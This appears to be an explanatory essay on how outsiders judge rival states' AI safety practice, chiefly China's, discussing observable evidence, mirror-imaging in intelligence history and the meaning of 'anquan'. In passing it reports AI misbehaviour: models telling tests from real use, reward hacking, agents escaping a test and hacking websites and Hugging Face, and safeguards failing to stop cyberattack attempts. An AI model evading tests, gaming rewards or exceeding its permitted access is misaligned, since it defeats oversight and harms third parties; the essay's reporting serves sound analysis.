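# Mirror-imaging and other biases in judging rivals' AI safety practice

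## What outsiders can see of a rival's AI safety practice

A developer's AI safety practice is what it does to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm, as distinct from what it says or publishes. Governments, laboratories and researchers try to judge the safety practice of developers in rival states, mostly from outside. A company or ministry can train a model, use it privately for months and then release it or keep it, and foreigners see at most the release. Analysts therefore have to piece together evidence from models that anyone can test, some research papers, official documents, remarks at summits and the occasional accident that becomes public.

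The harm takes two broad forms. People can misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks or make a weapon. Or the system can act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct, which researchers call loss of control. A developer can guard against one and neglect the other. A May 2026 headline in *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests advanced models, summed up a quarter's results as "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". A single verdict on how seriously a country takes AI safety would miss such a split, so it helps to look at each part of the practice separately.

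### The parts of safety practice

Alignment training aims to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Outsiders can see its results and sometimes a description of its methods. Once a model is public, anyone can test whether it lies or cheats on tasks. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, researchers can also study its internals. Chinese developers publish some of their methods. In October 2026, for example, Concordia AI covered how the company DeepSeek deals with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in its scoring without doing the real task. But a released model's good behaviour does not show how much alignment work its developer did. A developer that trains on the outputs of a competitor's model may pick up some of that model's behaviour without doing the work itself. The model may also behave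 worse in real use than in tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Outsiders can test whether any released model can do dangerous things, but the results don't show whether its developer checked before releasing it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models for their governments, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. One test set 41 tasks, each built on a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far the model got towards a working attack. Another put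 the model on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers reported that they could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, that their overall cyber score rested on the first benchmark alone, and that the simulated network had no active defenders.

None of this shows what Moonshot tested before release. It may have run similar tests and kept the results private, or it may have run none. Outsiders can see what a developer checked only if it chooses to publish, and what it publishes can mislead in either direction. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, built a safety benchmark that covered topics such as "Appeal for power". Yet its May 2025 update, according to the newsletter ChinAI, reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models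 to make things up. Without seeing the tests, a reader of the topic list would have credited CAICT with testing for power-seeking, while a reader of the results would have concluded that it cared about little besides factual errors. A later issue of AI Safety in China reported that version 2.0 of the benchmark had expanded to frontier risks, the severe risks that come with the most capable models.

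Misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can test these more directly than other parts of a rival's safety practice, because they only have to make the requests. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 this way and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Testers also have to know which safeguards they are testing, because a company can put some in the model and others in the service around it, and a download includes only those in the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, describes this arrangement at Alibaba Cloud, where the team that builds its Qwen models handles one layer and Alibaba's security team handles the other. Someone who downloads Qwen and finds that it complies with dangerous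 requests has probably learned only about the first layer. Results can also go out of date, and by late October Concordia AI was running the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense".

Developers use their strongest models for their own research, often before the public hears of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists what outsiders cannot reliably determine about that use: which systems are running, what they can do, what staff use them for, whether anyone follows the stated safety protocols, and what worrying behaviour turns up. An earlier paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), suggests that laboratories could run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones, but labels the idea speculative because outsiders lack insight into internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a California statute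 that requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a European code that asks developers to explain how they use their models in their own work. These documents help an analyst only with laboratories that file them in California or Brussels.

How well a company protects its model weights, the trained parameters a thief would copy, is just as hard to observe. The Future of Life Institute left spending on weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. Theft of an open-weight model stops being a concern once the model is released, but its developer may hold back stronger ones. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, that the Chinese may well "have things privately that are really, really good". RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export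 Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering whether to treat the theft or leak of Chinese model technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This suggests Beijing wants the technology protected, but it is poor evidence of how well any company does so.

Finally, outsiders can judge a company's response to an incident only if they learn of the incident. They may learn of it when a victim complains, a journalist investigates, an employee talks or the company discloses it, as the American laboratory OpenAI did when its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A failure that never leaves the company's own network has no outside victim, so employees are the likeliest source. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at any of the three Chinese companies it graded.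 One would therefore expect those companies to have a clean public record whether they had no failures or had failures that stayed inside their networks.

### Who judges, and what depends on the judgment

Intelligence services judge rivals' AI safety practice using sources the public never sees, but they sometimes publish findings. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, has reported on how a DeepSeek model distorts facts about the Baltic states. Government testers examine the models themselves. Think tanks read documents, and some send people to see for themselves. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, draws on visits to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Independent safety researchers grade companies, and the laboratories judge one another because their own promises depend on it. Several American companies have weakened their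 pledges to pause dangerous work, some by making a pause conditional on what competitors do.

Outside observers have interests, and they choose where to look. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official who wants tighter limits on Chinese AI, says that until 2026 UK AISI's published record covered only American systems. It also says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI's eventual published report on DeepSeek, which the South China Morning Post (2025) covered in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, used the phrase "adversary AI". The Just Security essay asserts that American developers conduct rigorous evaluations and publish extensive documentation while Chinese developers "do neither". Outsiders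 can check the claim about publishing, and it is too sweeping. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published both a framework for managing frontier risks and results from its own risk evaluations. Outsiders mostly have no way to check the claim about conducting evaluations.

Such judgments inform decisions about export controls. The same essay proposes that test results should determine which Chinese models American firms may host, and for which uses. Such judgments also matter in talks between the US and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, ABC News reported, and by November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. How much the Americans should offer, and how far they should rely on what they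 hear, depends on what Chinese developers already do. At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for AI that "always remains under human control", in the words of the state newspaper Global Times. Negotiators have to decide whether he was describing current practice, stating an aspiration or being polite. The meaning of "incident" is also unsettled, and one investor, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would include a stolen model.

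Judgments about a rival state's safety practice matter most when that state might steal the weights of an advanced model. The harm from a theft depends partly on what the model can do and partly on whether the rival tests it, confines it and keeps the copy from leaking further. The developer can measure the model's abilities, but it could be far wrong about the rival's precautions and never find out. A developer that assumes the rival will be careful will estimate a lower risk of loss of control than one that assumes it will be careless, and may spend less on security.

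### Weighing what is visible

Four terms are useful in making such judgments, and a restaurant illustrates them. Suppose a diner who can see only the dining room wants to know whether the kitchen is dirty. "The kitchen is dirty" is a hypothesis, a claim that may be true or false and that evidence can count for or against. The base rate is how often the claim is true in comparable cases, and it gives the diner a starting estimate. If inspectors in that town fail one kitchen in ten, the base rate is one in ten. A clean tablecloth should not change the estimate, since restaurants with dirty kitchens lay clean tablecloths just as often. A cockroach on the wall should raise it, because it is diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability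 if the other is true. If diners see a cockroach on 20 visits in 100 where the kitchen is dirty and on 1 in 100 where it is clean, the ratio is 20, and the chance that this kitchen is dirty rises from one in ten to a little over two in three.

Much of what outsiders see of a rival's AI programme is weak evidence of how seriously the rival takes safety. In 2026 China was weighing limits on foreign access to its models, which looks like caution. A contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, could not tell whether the idea came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing know-how. If either motive would produce the same policy, the policy does little to show that China is being careful. A poor safety grade for a Chinese company is also weak evidence about China in particular, because the base rate of poor grades is high. The best overall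 grade in the Future of Life Institute's index was a C+, and the three companies with an F were one American, one Chinese and one French. The institute concedes that its graders struggle to separate poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

### Where the evidence runs out

Public evidence is most plentiful for Chinese companies, because they publish some of their research and release models that outsiders can test. It is still incomplete: of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Little was publicly reported about China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes for months after its launch in February 2025, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that June.

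The evidence on the Chinese military is thinner and of a different kind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics, because it considered high-level plans a poor guide to practice. The articles show concern about AI systems that an enemy could fool or hack, and about unintended escalation. They do not show what the armed forces do with a system that fails a test, and they predate the current generation of models. The Chinese experts also tended to overestimate American military AI, at times because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections.

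Outsiders can see almost nothing of AI safety practice in Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Future of Life Institute grades no company from any of them. China nominated an adviser to the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, but none of these three countries is listed as having done so. Outside testers have no prominent Iranian or North Korean model to examine as they examined Kimi K3. Judgments about the three rest largely on general knowledge of their governments, and analysts should treat them as tentative. Analysts also shouldn't assume that findings about China apply to the other three just because Washington counts all four as adversaries.

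When outsiders lack evidence about a rival's safety practice, they rely on assumptions, two of which bias their judgment in opposite directions. Mirror-imaging, an error that Richards Heuer of the CIA warned analysts about, is assuming that another actor thinks or acts as the analyst's own side would. Under the presumption of recklessness, analysts take an adversary's carelessness as given and explain away evidence of care.

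## What mirror-imaging is and when it misleads

When analysts don't know how a foreign government thinks, they may predict its behavior by assuming it will do what the United States would do under similar circumstances. Heuer (1999) calls this mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. On this definition, an analyst who says that Moscow and Washington want the same thing is mirror-imaging only if she lacks good evidence for it and relies on American habits instead. Heuer tells analysts to be suspicious of any reasoning that starts with "if I were running the Indian Government".

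His plainest example dates from 1977, when American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they saw no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful to South Africa. They were judging South Africa's needs from an American point of view, which its government did not share. In 1993 the country's president disclosed that it had built six bombs.

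Heuer accepts mirror-imaging when analysts cannot find out what the other country is thinking. He writes that it then "may be the only alternative", but asks them not to put much confidence in the result. This follows from his account of how people reason. Analysts interpret new information through beliefs they already hold, and an analyst who knows little about a foreign government has mostly beliefs about her own to draw on. If she refused to assume anything, she would have nothing to report. How much weight she gives the mirror image, and whether she drops it when better evidence arrives, therefore matter more than whether she starts from one.

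### How it differs from similar errors

Psychologists have studied a related habit in ordinary people, the false consensus effect. People tend to see their own choices as more common than people who choose differently think they are. For *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board with a slogan such as "Eat at Joe's", and to estimate how many of their peers would agree to do it. Students who agreed estimated on average that 62% of others would too, while those who refused estimated 33%.

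The students were generalising from their personal choices to people much like themselves. A mirror-imaging analyst usually generalises from her government's habits to one foreign government, and she may not share those habits. For example, a dove at the Pentagon who expects the Russian general staff to behave like her hawkish colleagues is mirror-imaging, though she is not projecting her own preferences.

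Intelligence officers disagree about whether mirror-imaging is the same as assuming that a rival is rational. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA, treats the two as a single bias. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) describes them as related but separate. Smith's version is more useful, because a leader is rational if he picks sensible means to his ends, whatever those ends are.

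In one of Davis's examples, CIA analysts watched Egypt mobilise its forces in 1973 but did not expect it to attack Israel. They believed that a shrewd authoritarian leader would not start a war he knew he would lose badly, since defeat would threaten his hold on power. But President Anwar Sadat was convinced that he would lose power if he did not risk a war, and he hoped that fighting would restart negotiations over the Sinai. The analysts were right that he was rational but wrong about what he feared and what he wanted from the war.

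Empathy here means working out how things look to someone else, given what he knows, wants and fears. It does not require liking him. In principle it corrects mirror-imaging, but an analyst can easily mistake mirror-imaging for empathy. Rob Johnston, an anthropologist who interviewed hundreds of American intelligence professionals for the CIA's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), argues that people who try to "think like them" too often apply the logic of their own culture without noticing.

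Knowing the other side's doctrine may not be enough either. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, recalled an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff of former Communists. The group soon produced impeccable Marxist answers to Soviet problems, but Kent thought Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored those answers.

### Cuba, 1962

Critics can call almost any intelligence failure mirror-imaging after the event, since a government that surprises Washington has done something Washington did not expect. To show that mirror-imaging caused the failure, they would have to show that the analysts had a gap in their knowledge, filled it with American assumptions, and would probably have reached a different judgment with a better assumption.

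In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were carrying large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a secret estimate of the equipment's purpose, was issued by American intelligence agencies on 19 September. The analysts concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by basing nuclear ballistic missiles in Cuba, but that doing so would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would mean taking far greater risks than Moscow had before. They thought even a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

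Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, defended his office by pointing out that it had no direct evidence of missiles when it finished the estimate. Ground observers sent in more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the photographs, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could relate to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of those should have raised the alarm, but that none had arrived in time. Other records support him on the timing. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, dates the first credible report from a human source to 21 September, two days after the estimate. A timetable in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis* puts the start of work at the San Cristobal missile sites between 15 and 20 September.

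Kent describes how his office filled this gap. The analysts looked at how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier Cold War crises. They also considered how angry Americans were about a communist government in Cuba, and assumed the Soviets must know this. They concluded from the pattern of past Soviet policy that Moscow would not run such a risk "in Cuba of all places".

Most of this reasoning is not mirror-imaging by Heuer's definition, because the analysts were extrapolating from Soviet behaviour. Crude mirror-imaging would have suggested that the Soviets might put missiles in Cuba, since the United States had stationed ballistic missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that missiles were coming, and he reasoned partly from American practice. In a cable of 16 September, later published by CIA historians, he wrote that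 he had seen American missiles installed in Britain and Italy and could imagine how the Soviets might package theirs to be ready within hours of clearing a site. He also doubted that Moscow would build such expensive air defences in Cuba unless it had something to hide. After the estimate came out, he argued that Moscow might take an unexpected risk because a base there would give it a strong bargaining position elsewhere. McCone was right about the missiles, but one success doesn't show that his method was better.

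The analysts made an American assumption when they supposed that Moscow knew how Americans felt. Smith finds no sign that anyone checked this. He writes that they essentially modeled a Soviet decision-maker as a Western rational actor who spoke Russian and understood American public opinion. Kent's essay supports the criticism. He writes that estimators generally take for granted that a foreign leader is in his right mind, cannot decide alone on a whim, knows his country's interests and is well informed. His office missed the decision, he wrote, "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

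Kent has a point, because his analysts correctly predicted that the United States would react strongly. But they also assumed Khrushchev knew what they knew. Kent later wondered whether the Kremlin had trusted stolen documents over its ambassador's reports from Washington.

The analysts may also have misjudged what Khrushchev was weighing. Davis writes that Khrushchev thought ignoring American warnings was less dangerous to his own position than refusing his generals, who wanted to close the nuclear gap with the United States by some other, costlier means. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, gives more weight to Khrushchev's fear that the Americans would invade Cuba, and adds that Khrushchev expected working missiles to stop them from acting. Either account makes the decision look much less like a blunder no sane leader would make.

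Smith calls it debatable whether a better assumption would have changed the estimate, though he thinks a check might have led the analysts to state the assumption openly and qualify their forecast. Soviet secrecy also contributed to the error. Heitchue (2022) describes how a small group of officials carried every message about the operation by hand. Davis adds that the analysts knew President Kennedy would welcome a reassuring answer. Mirror-imaging explains one weak premise, but the error owed more to the analysts' trust that Soviet leaders would go on behaving as they had before.

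### India, 1998

On 11 May 1998 India began a series of nuclear tests that American agencies had not warned of. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which led the coalition that had taken office in March, had said in its manifesto that it would exercise the option to bring nuclear weapons into India's arsenal. The CIA's director asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah partly blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". He told reporters that American officials had expected the BJP to campaign on its platform and then quietly drop the difficult parts in office, as Western parties often do. Heuer identifies another false assumption, that fear of American economic sanctions would deter the new government from testing.

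The term "mirror-imaging" fits the Indian case better than the Cuban one. Analysts did not know what the BJP would do about its promise, and by Jeremiah's account they assumed it would act as American politicians do. The party's published intentions were a better guide.

Mirror-imaging was not the only cause, though. The day after the first tests, CIA (1998) said that India had gone to some lengths to conceal its activities and intentions. India had good reason to, because in late 1995 American agencies had spotted test preparations at the same desert site and American diplomats had pressed India to stop. That pressure may have taught Indian officials something about what the Americans could see. Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, attributed the failure to too little American attention and successful Indian secrecy, DNA India reported.

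The Americans had also failed to warn of India's first nuclear test, in 1974, under a different Indian government. National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes an official post-mortem that found that policymakers had given the Indian programme a low priority, that there was "no sense of urgency", and that analysis fell off in the 20 months before the test. National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* calls the official explanations of the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar". Low priority and Indian secrecy could account for both failures, which makes them a simpler explanation than one that relies on how Americans read the BJP.

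Both kinds of explanation can be right, because they cover different mistakes. If American officials read the manifesto as campaign talk, that helps explain why they did not expect a test, while concealment and inattention help explain why they missed the preparations for one. Jeremiah made his diagnosis after the event, and secrecy rules kept him from discussing many of his recommendations in public, so outsiders could not check how much of the failure he traced to each cause.

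### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, after his officials concluded that they added little to American security. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but has no system of inspections. Moscow then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Many American officials and scientists doubted for years that the Soviets would do this. Critics attributed these doubts to mirror-imaging, arguing that Americans had decided the weapons were of little use to a nuclear power and so assumed that Soviet generals thought the same.

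This is plausible as a description of one premise, but American opinion was never uniform. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities there blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980, and in 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme in breach of the treaty.

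Some doubters also had reasons that did not depend on what Soviet generals thought. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson considered the meat explanation plausible, since people do catch anthrax from infected meat. He later led the team that investigated the outbreak on site and showed, in 1994, that the anthrax had escaped from a military facility. A vaccine plant can also look much like a weapons plant. Such ambiguous evidence would have left a careful analyst unsure even if she assumed nothing about Soviet motives. Mirror-imaging may have prolonged the doubts, but it is hard to show that it caused them.

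Better testimony for the same error comes from the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly running a programme of their own. He gave up the idea after touring American sites in 1991. This is one man's memoir, and the belief was convenient for someone whose job was making weapons. But he suspected the Americans of hiding the same kind of programme he worked on.

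### When projection is good reasoning

Projecting one's own behaviour onto others is often not a mistake, despite these cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (1989) that a person's own behaviour is a valid sample of one from a group she belongs to. A sample of one is weak evidence, but someone who has nothing better should use it.

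The arithmetic is short. Suppose you have no idea what share of people would act as you do, so you treat every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and it gives an expected share of 1/2. You then observe one member of the group, yourself, acting this way. If the true share is p, the chance that a random member acts this way is also p, so your observation is likely if p is high and unlikely if p is low. Bayes' rule tells you to weight each possible value of p by that chance. The new expected share is the average of p with those weights:

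∫ p · p dp ÷ ∫ p dp = 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

By this reasoning, a student who agreed to wear the board in the sandwich-board experiment should have expected 2/3 of her peers to agree, and a student who refused should have expected 1/3 to agree. The students' average estimates were 62% and 33%. The gap that Ross and his colleagues took as a sign of bias is almost exactly what sensible people would produce if their own choice were their only evidence about their classmates. The students did know other things about their classmates, so some bias may remain, but the gap alone does not prove it.

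In this model your own case counts the same as anyone else's. After n observations, including your own, of which k match your behaviour, the expected share of people who act as you do is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If you see one other person do the opposite of what you did, the estimate falls back to 1/2. If 5 of 20 other people acted like you, adding yourself moves the estimate only from 27% to 30%. Projection is therefore most useful to an analyst who knows almost nothing, and she should rely on it less as she learns more.

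In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (1987), Stephen Hoch asked people to predict the opinions of others and compared their predictions with what those others actually thought. Projecting their own opinions often made the predictions more accurate, and in some comparisons people would have done better if they had relied on their own opinions more than they did.

All this assumes that you and the person you are judging belong to the same population. Suppose there is only an even chance that a foreign government resembles yours in the relevant way, and that otherwise your own behaviour is no evidence of what it will do. The chance that it will act as you do is then about 58%, halfway between 2/3 (if it resembles yours) and 1/2 (if it doesn't). Asking more of your colleagues what they would do doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are only evidence about your own side.

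Johnston's example of his own mirror-imaging shows how someone can pick the wrong population. When Chinese students occupied Tiananmen Square in 1989, he was an American college student. He assumed that any right-minded person in China outside the ruling elite would support democracy, and that the people of Beijing would come to the students' aid. He expected the government to compromise, but the army cleared the square by force and, in his account, most of the city watched.

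Years later he and his wife interviewed hundreds of people in and around Beijing, and found many for whom the protests had brought back the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s, when student Red Guards terrorised the country. People had reason to be careful when discussing the crackdown with foreigners, so the interviews are imperfect evidence. A survey from 1987, two years before the protests, is less affected by that problem. The Chinese academic Min Qi asked 1,373 people to choose the statement that best described democracy. Only 6.6% chose electing leaders and 3.4% chose limits on power, while 25% chose guidance by the Communist Party. On this question Johnston was representative of young, educated people in Chinese cities, who were a small minority of the country.

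An analyst who projects her own government's choices onto a rival can do worse than one who guesses at random. If one superpower gives up biological weapons, the other has more to gain by keeping them, because it would be the only one to have them. One side's restraint could then be a reason to expect less restraint from the other.

Projection works better where both sides face the same practical constraints. McCone could learn something about Soviet missile crews from American ones because both had to pour concrete and connect the same sorts of equipment. He could learn much less from American installations about why Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba. Similarly, an engineer in California can probably guess more reliably how a laboratory in Hangzhou trains its models than which dangers its managers worry about.

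## Assuming that rivals share Western ideas of alignment

A manager in Hangzhou may not mean by "safety" what a researcher in San Francisco means, which is partly why it is hard to guess which dangers he worries about. Many Western researchers use "AI safety" mainly for alignment and preventing loss of control. An analyst who assumes that Chinese officials and developers mean the same thing may misread them. She may look in China for the institutions that Western governments built, and draw conclusions when she doesn't find them. She may also assume that China wants to build the same kind of AI and is in the same hurry.

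### What Chinese officials mean by anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers, so translators have to choose. On the title page of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a set of Chinese guidelines from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, anquan is translated as "safety" in the document's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Translators also disagree about the same passage. In the official English text of Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he calls for a stronger "line of security". *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates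 the passage as "reinforce the safety baseline".

Chinese regulators have mostly used the word "safety" to mean social stability and control of information. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues, who reported on the Shanghai conference, that the working definition of safety was security and information control. China's 2023 rules for generative AI concentrated on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. In a November 2025 report summarised by AI Safety in China, the state think tank CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

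Suppose a Chinese official promises an American negotiator stricter anquan assessments before companies release new models. The negotiator may picture testers checking whether a model deceives its users or resists shutdown. The official may have in mind checks that the model won't give politically sensitive answers. Both could leave believing they had agreed. Some experts on both sides know about the problem. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI since 2019. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, the talks have produced three reports devoted to terminology.

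CAICT's report also shows that Chinese experts can understand the Western idea without giving it the same priority. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control as very severe but gave it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher because, though less severe, they are likely now. CAICT still recommended that China monitor loss of control over the long term and prepare for it technically.

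A Western researcher could accept all of those ratings and still put loss of control first if she thought preparations had to begin years before the danger arrived. CAICT may also have since changed its view of how likely loss of control is. It published the ranking eight months before agents built by OpenAI escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In 2026, Chinese leaders began to use anquan more broadly. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must stay "always under human control" and that governments should constantly refine "measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January, he had raised it about future technologies in general. Paul Triolo, who wrote part of the report by Graylin and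 colleagues, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

Arcesati is more careful: she thinks Xi probably meant AI systems running out of control, but she is not sure that China's leaders worry about alignment in the international AI safety community's sense. She writes that "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal ran an essay that seemed to favour an even wider meaning, in which human control includes preserving people's own judgment and power.

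Xi also warned of the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Graylin report, reads this as a distinction between risks internal and external to AI systems, and sees an overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. But the Chinese governance framework suggests another reading of "secondary", because it lists secondary risks separately from both inherent risks and risks in how people apply AI. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, gives employment and ethics as examples of secondary risks in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from Chinese state television. "Inherent" may well include misalignment, but a reader who takes "secondary" to mean misuse is probably applying a familiar Western pair of categories.

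The framework is better evidence of a change than the speech because it is longer and more specific. Technical Committee 260 published version 3.0 in September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control, and nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages cover agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, from a year earlier, alongside the Party's usual concern with information content. The framework is not law, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a yardstick.

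A policy on agents that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it. This may be narrower than the Western idea of loss of control, which includes agents that hide their aims or resist correction. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in an operational sense without doing either. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, came closer to the Western idea by warning of advanced models that bypass test environments and attack real systems outside. Less than two weeks later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security because American models could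 endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, covers both warnings.

Graylin and Triolo came back from Shanghai with different views of how far the change has gone. Graylin concluded that regulators still cared mainly about content and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win their support. Triolo thought that the meaning of anquan was beginning to widen. Graylin relied on people close to the regulators, while Triolo also drew on panels and talks where safety researchers were prominent, so each may have heard what his contacts cared about. The new framework, published two months later, supports Triolo on what Chinese officials write, but Graylin's contacts were better placed to know what regulators check when a company submits a model.

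### Where is China's AI safety institute?

Once Britain and the United States had their testing institutes, foreign observers asked where China's AI safety institute was. Triolo writes that this was their main question for about two years, and that it may have been the wrong one. In his account, Beijing spreads the work over many organisations, as it does in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, including OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of benchmarks. Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work on which risks to test for and on international standards. CAICT and Technical Committee 260 write domestic standards.

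Alongside a summit in Paris in February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua at its centre, that mainly represented China in international discussions and also advised the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Unlike the English name, the Chinese name calls the body a "research network" and puts "development" before "safety".

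The British and American institutes were notable for testing models themselves and for being part of government. Singer and his co-authors saw few signs that CnAISDA would do its own testing, and they could not establish its exact relationship to the government. Some of its members do run evaluations, including tests of whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. Like CnAISDA, the Canadian, French and Indian institutes are coalitions built out of existing organisations. Singer and his co-authors think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, though several of the experts involved appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks.

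CnAISDA's role may not last, either. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding signatories. Its agenda is mostly training and infrastructure for developing countries and has little to do with testing models.

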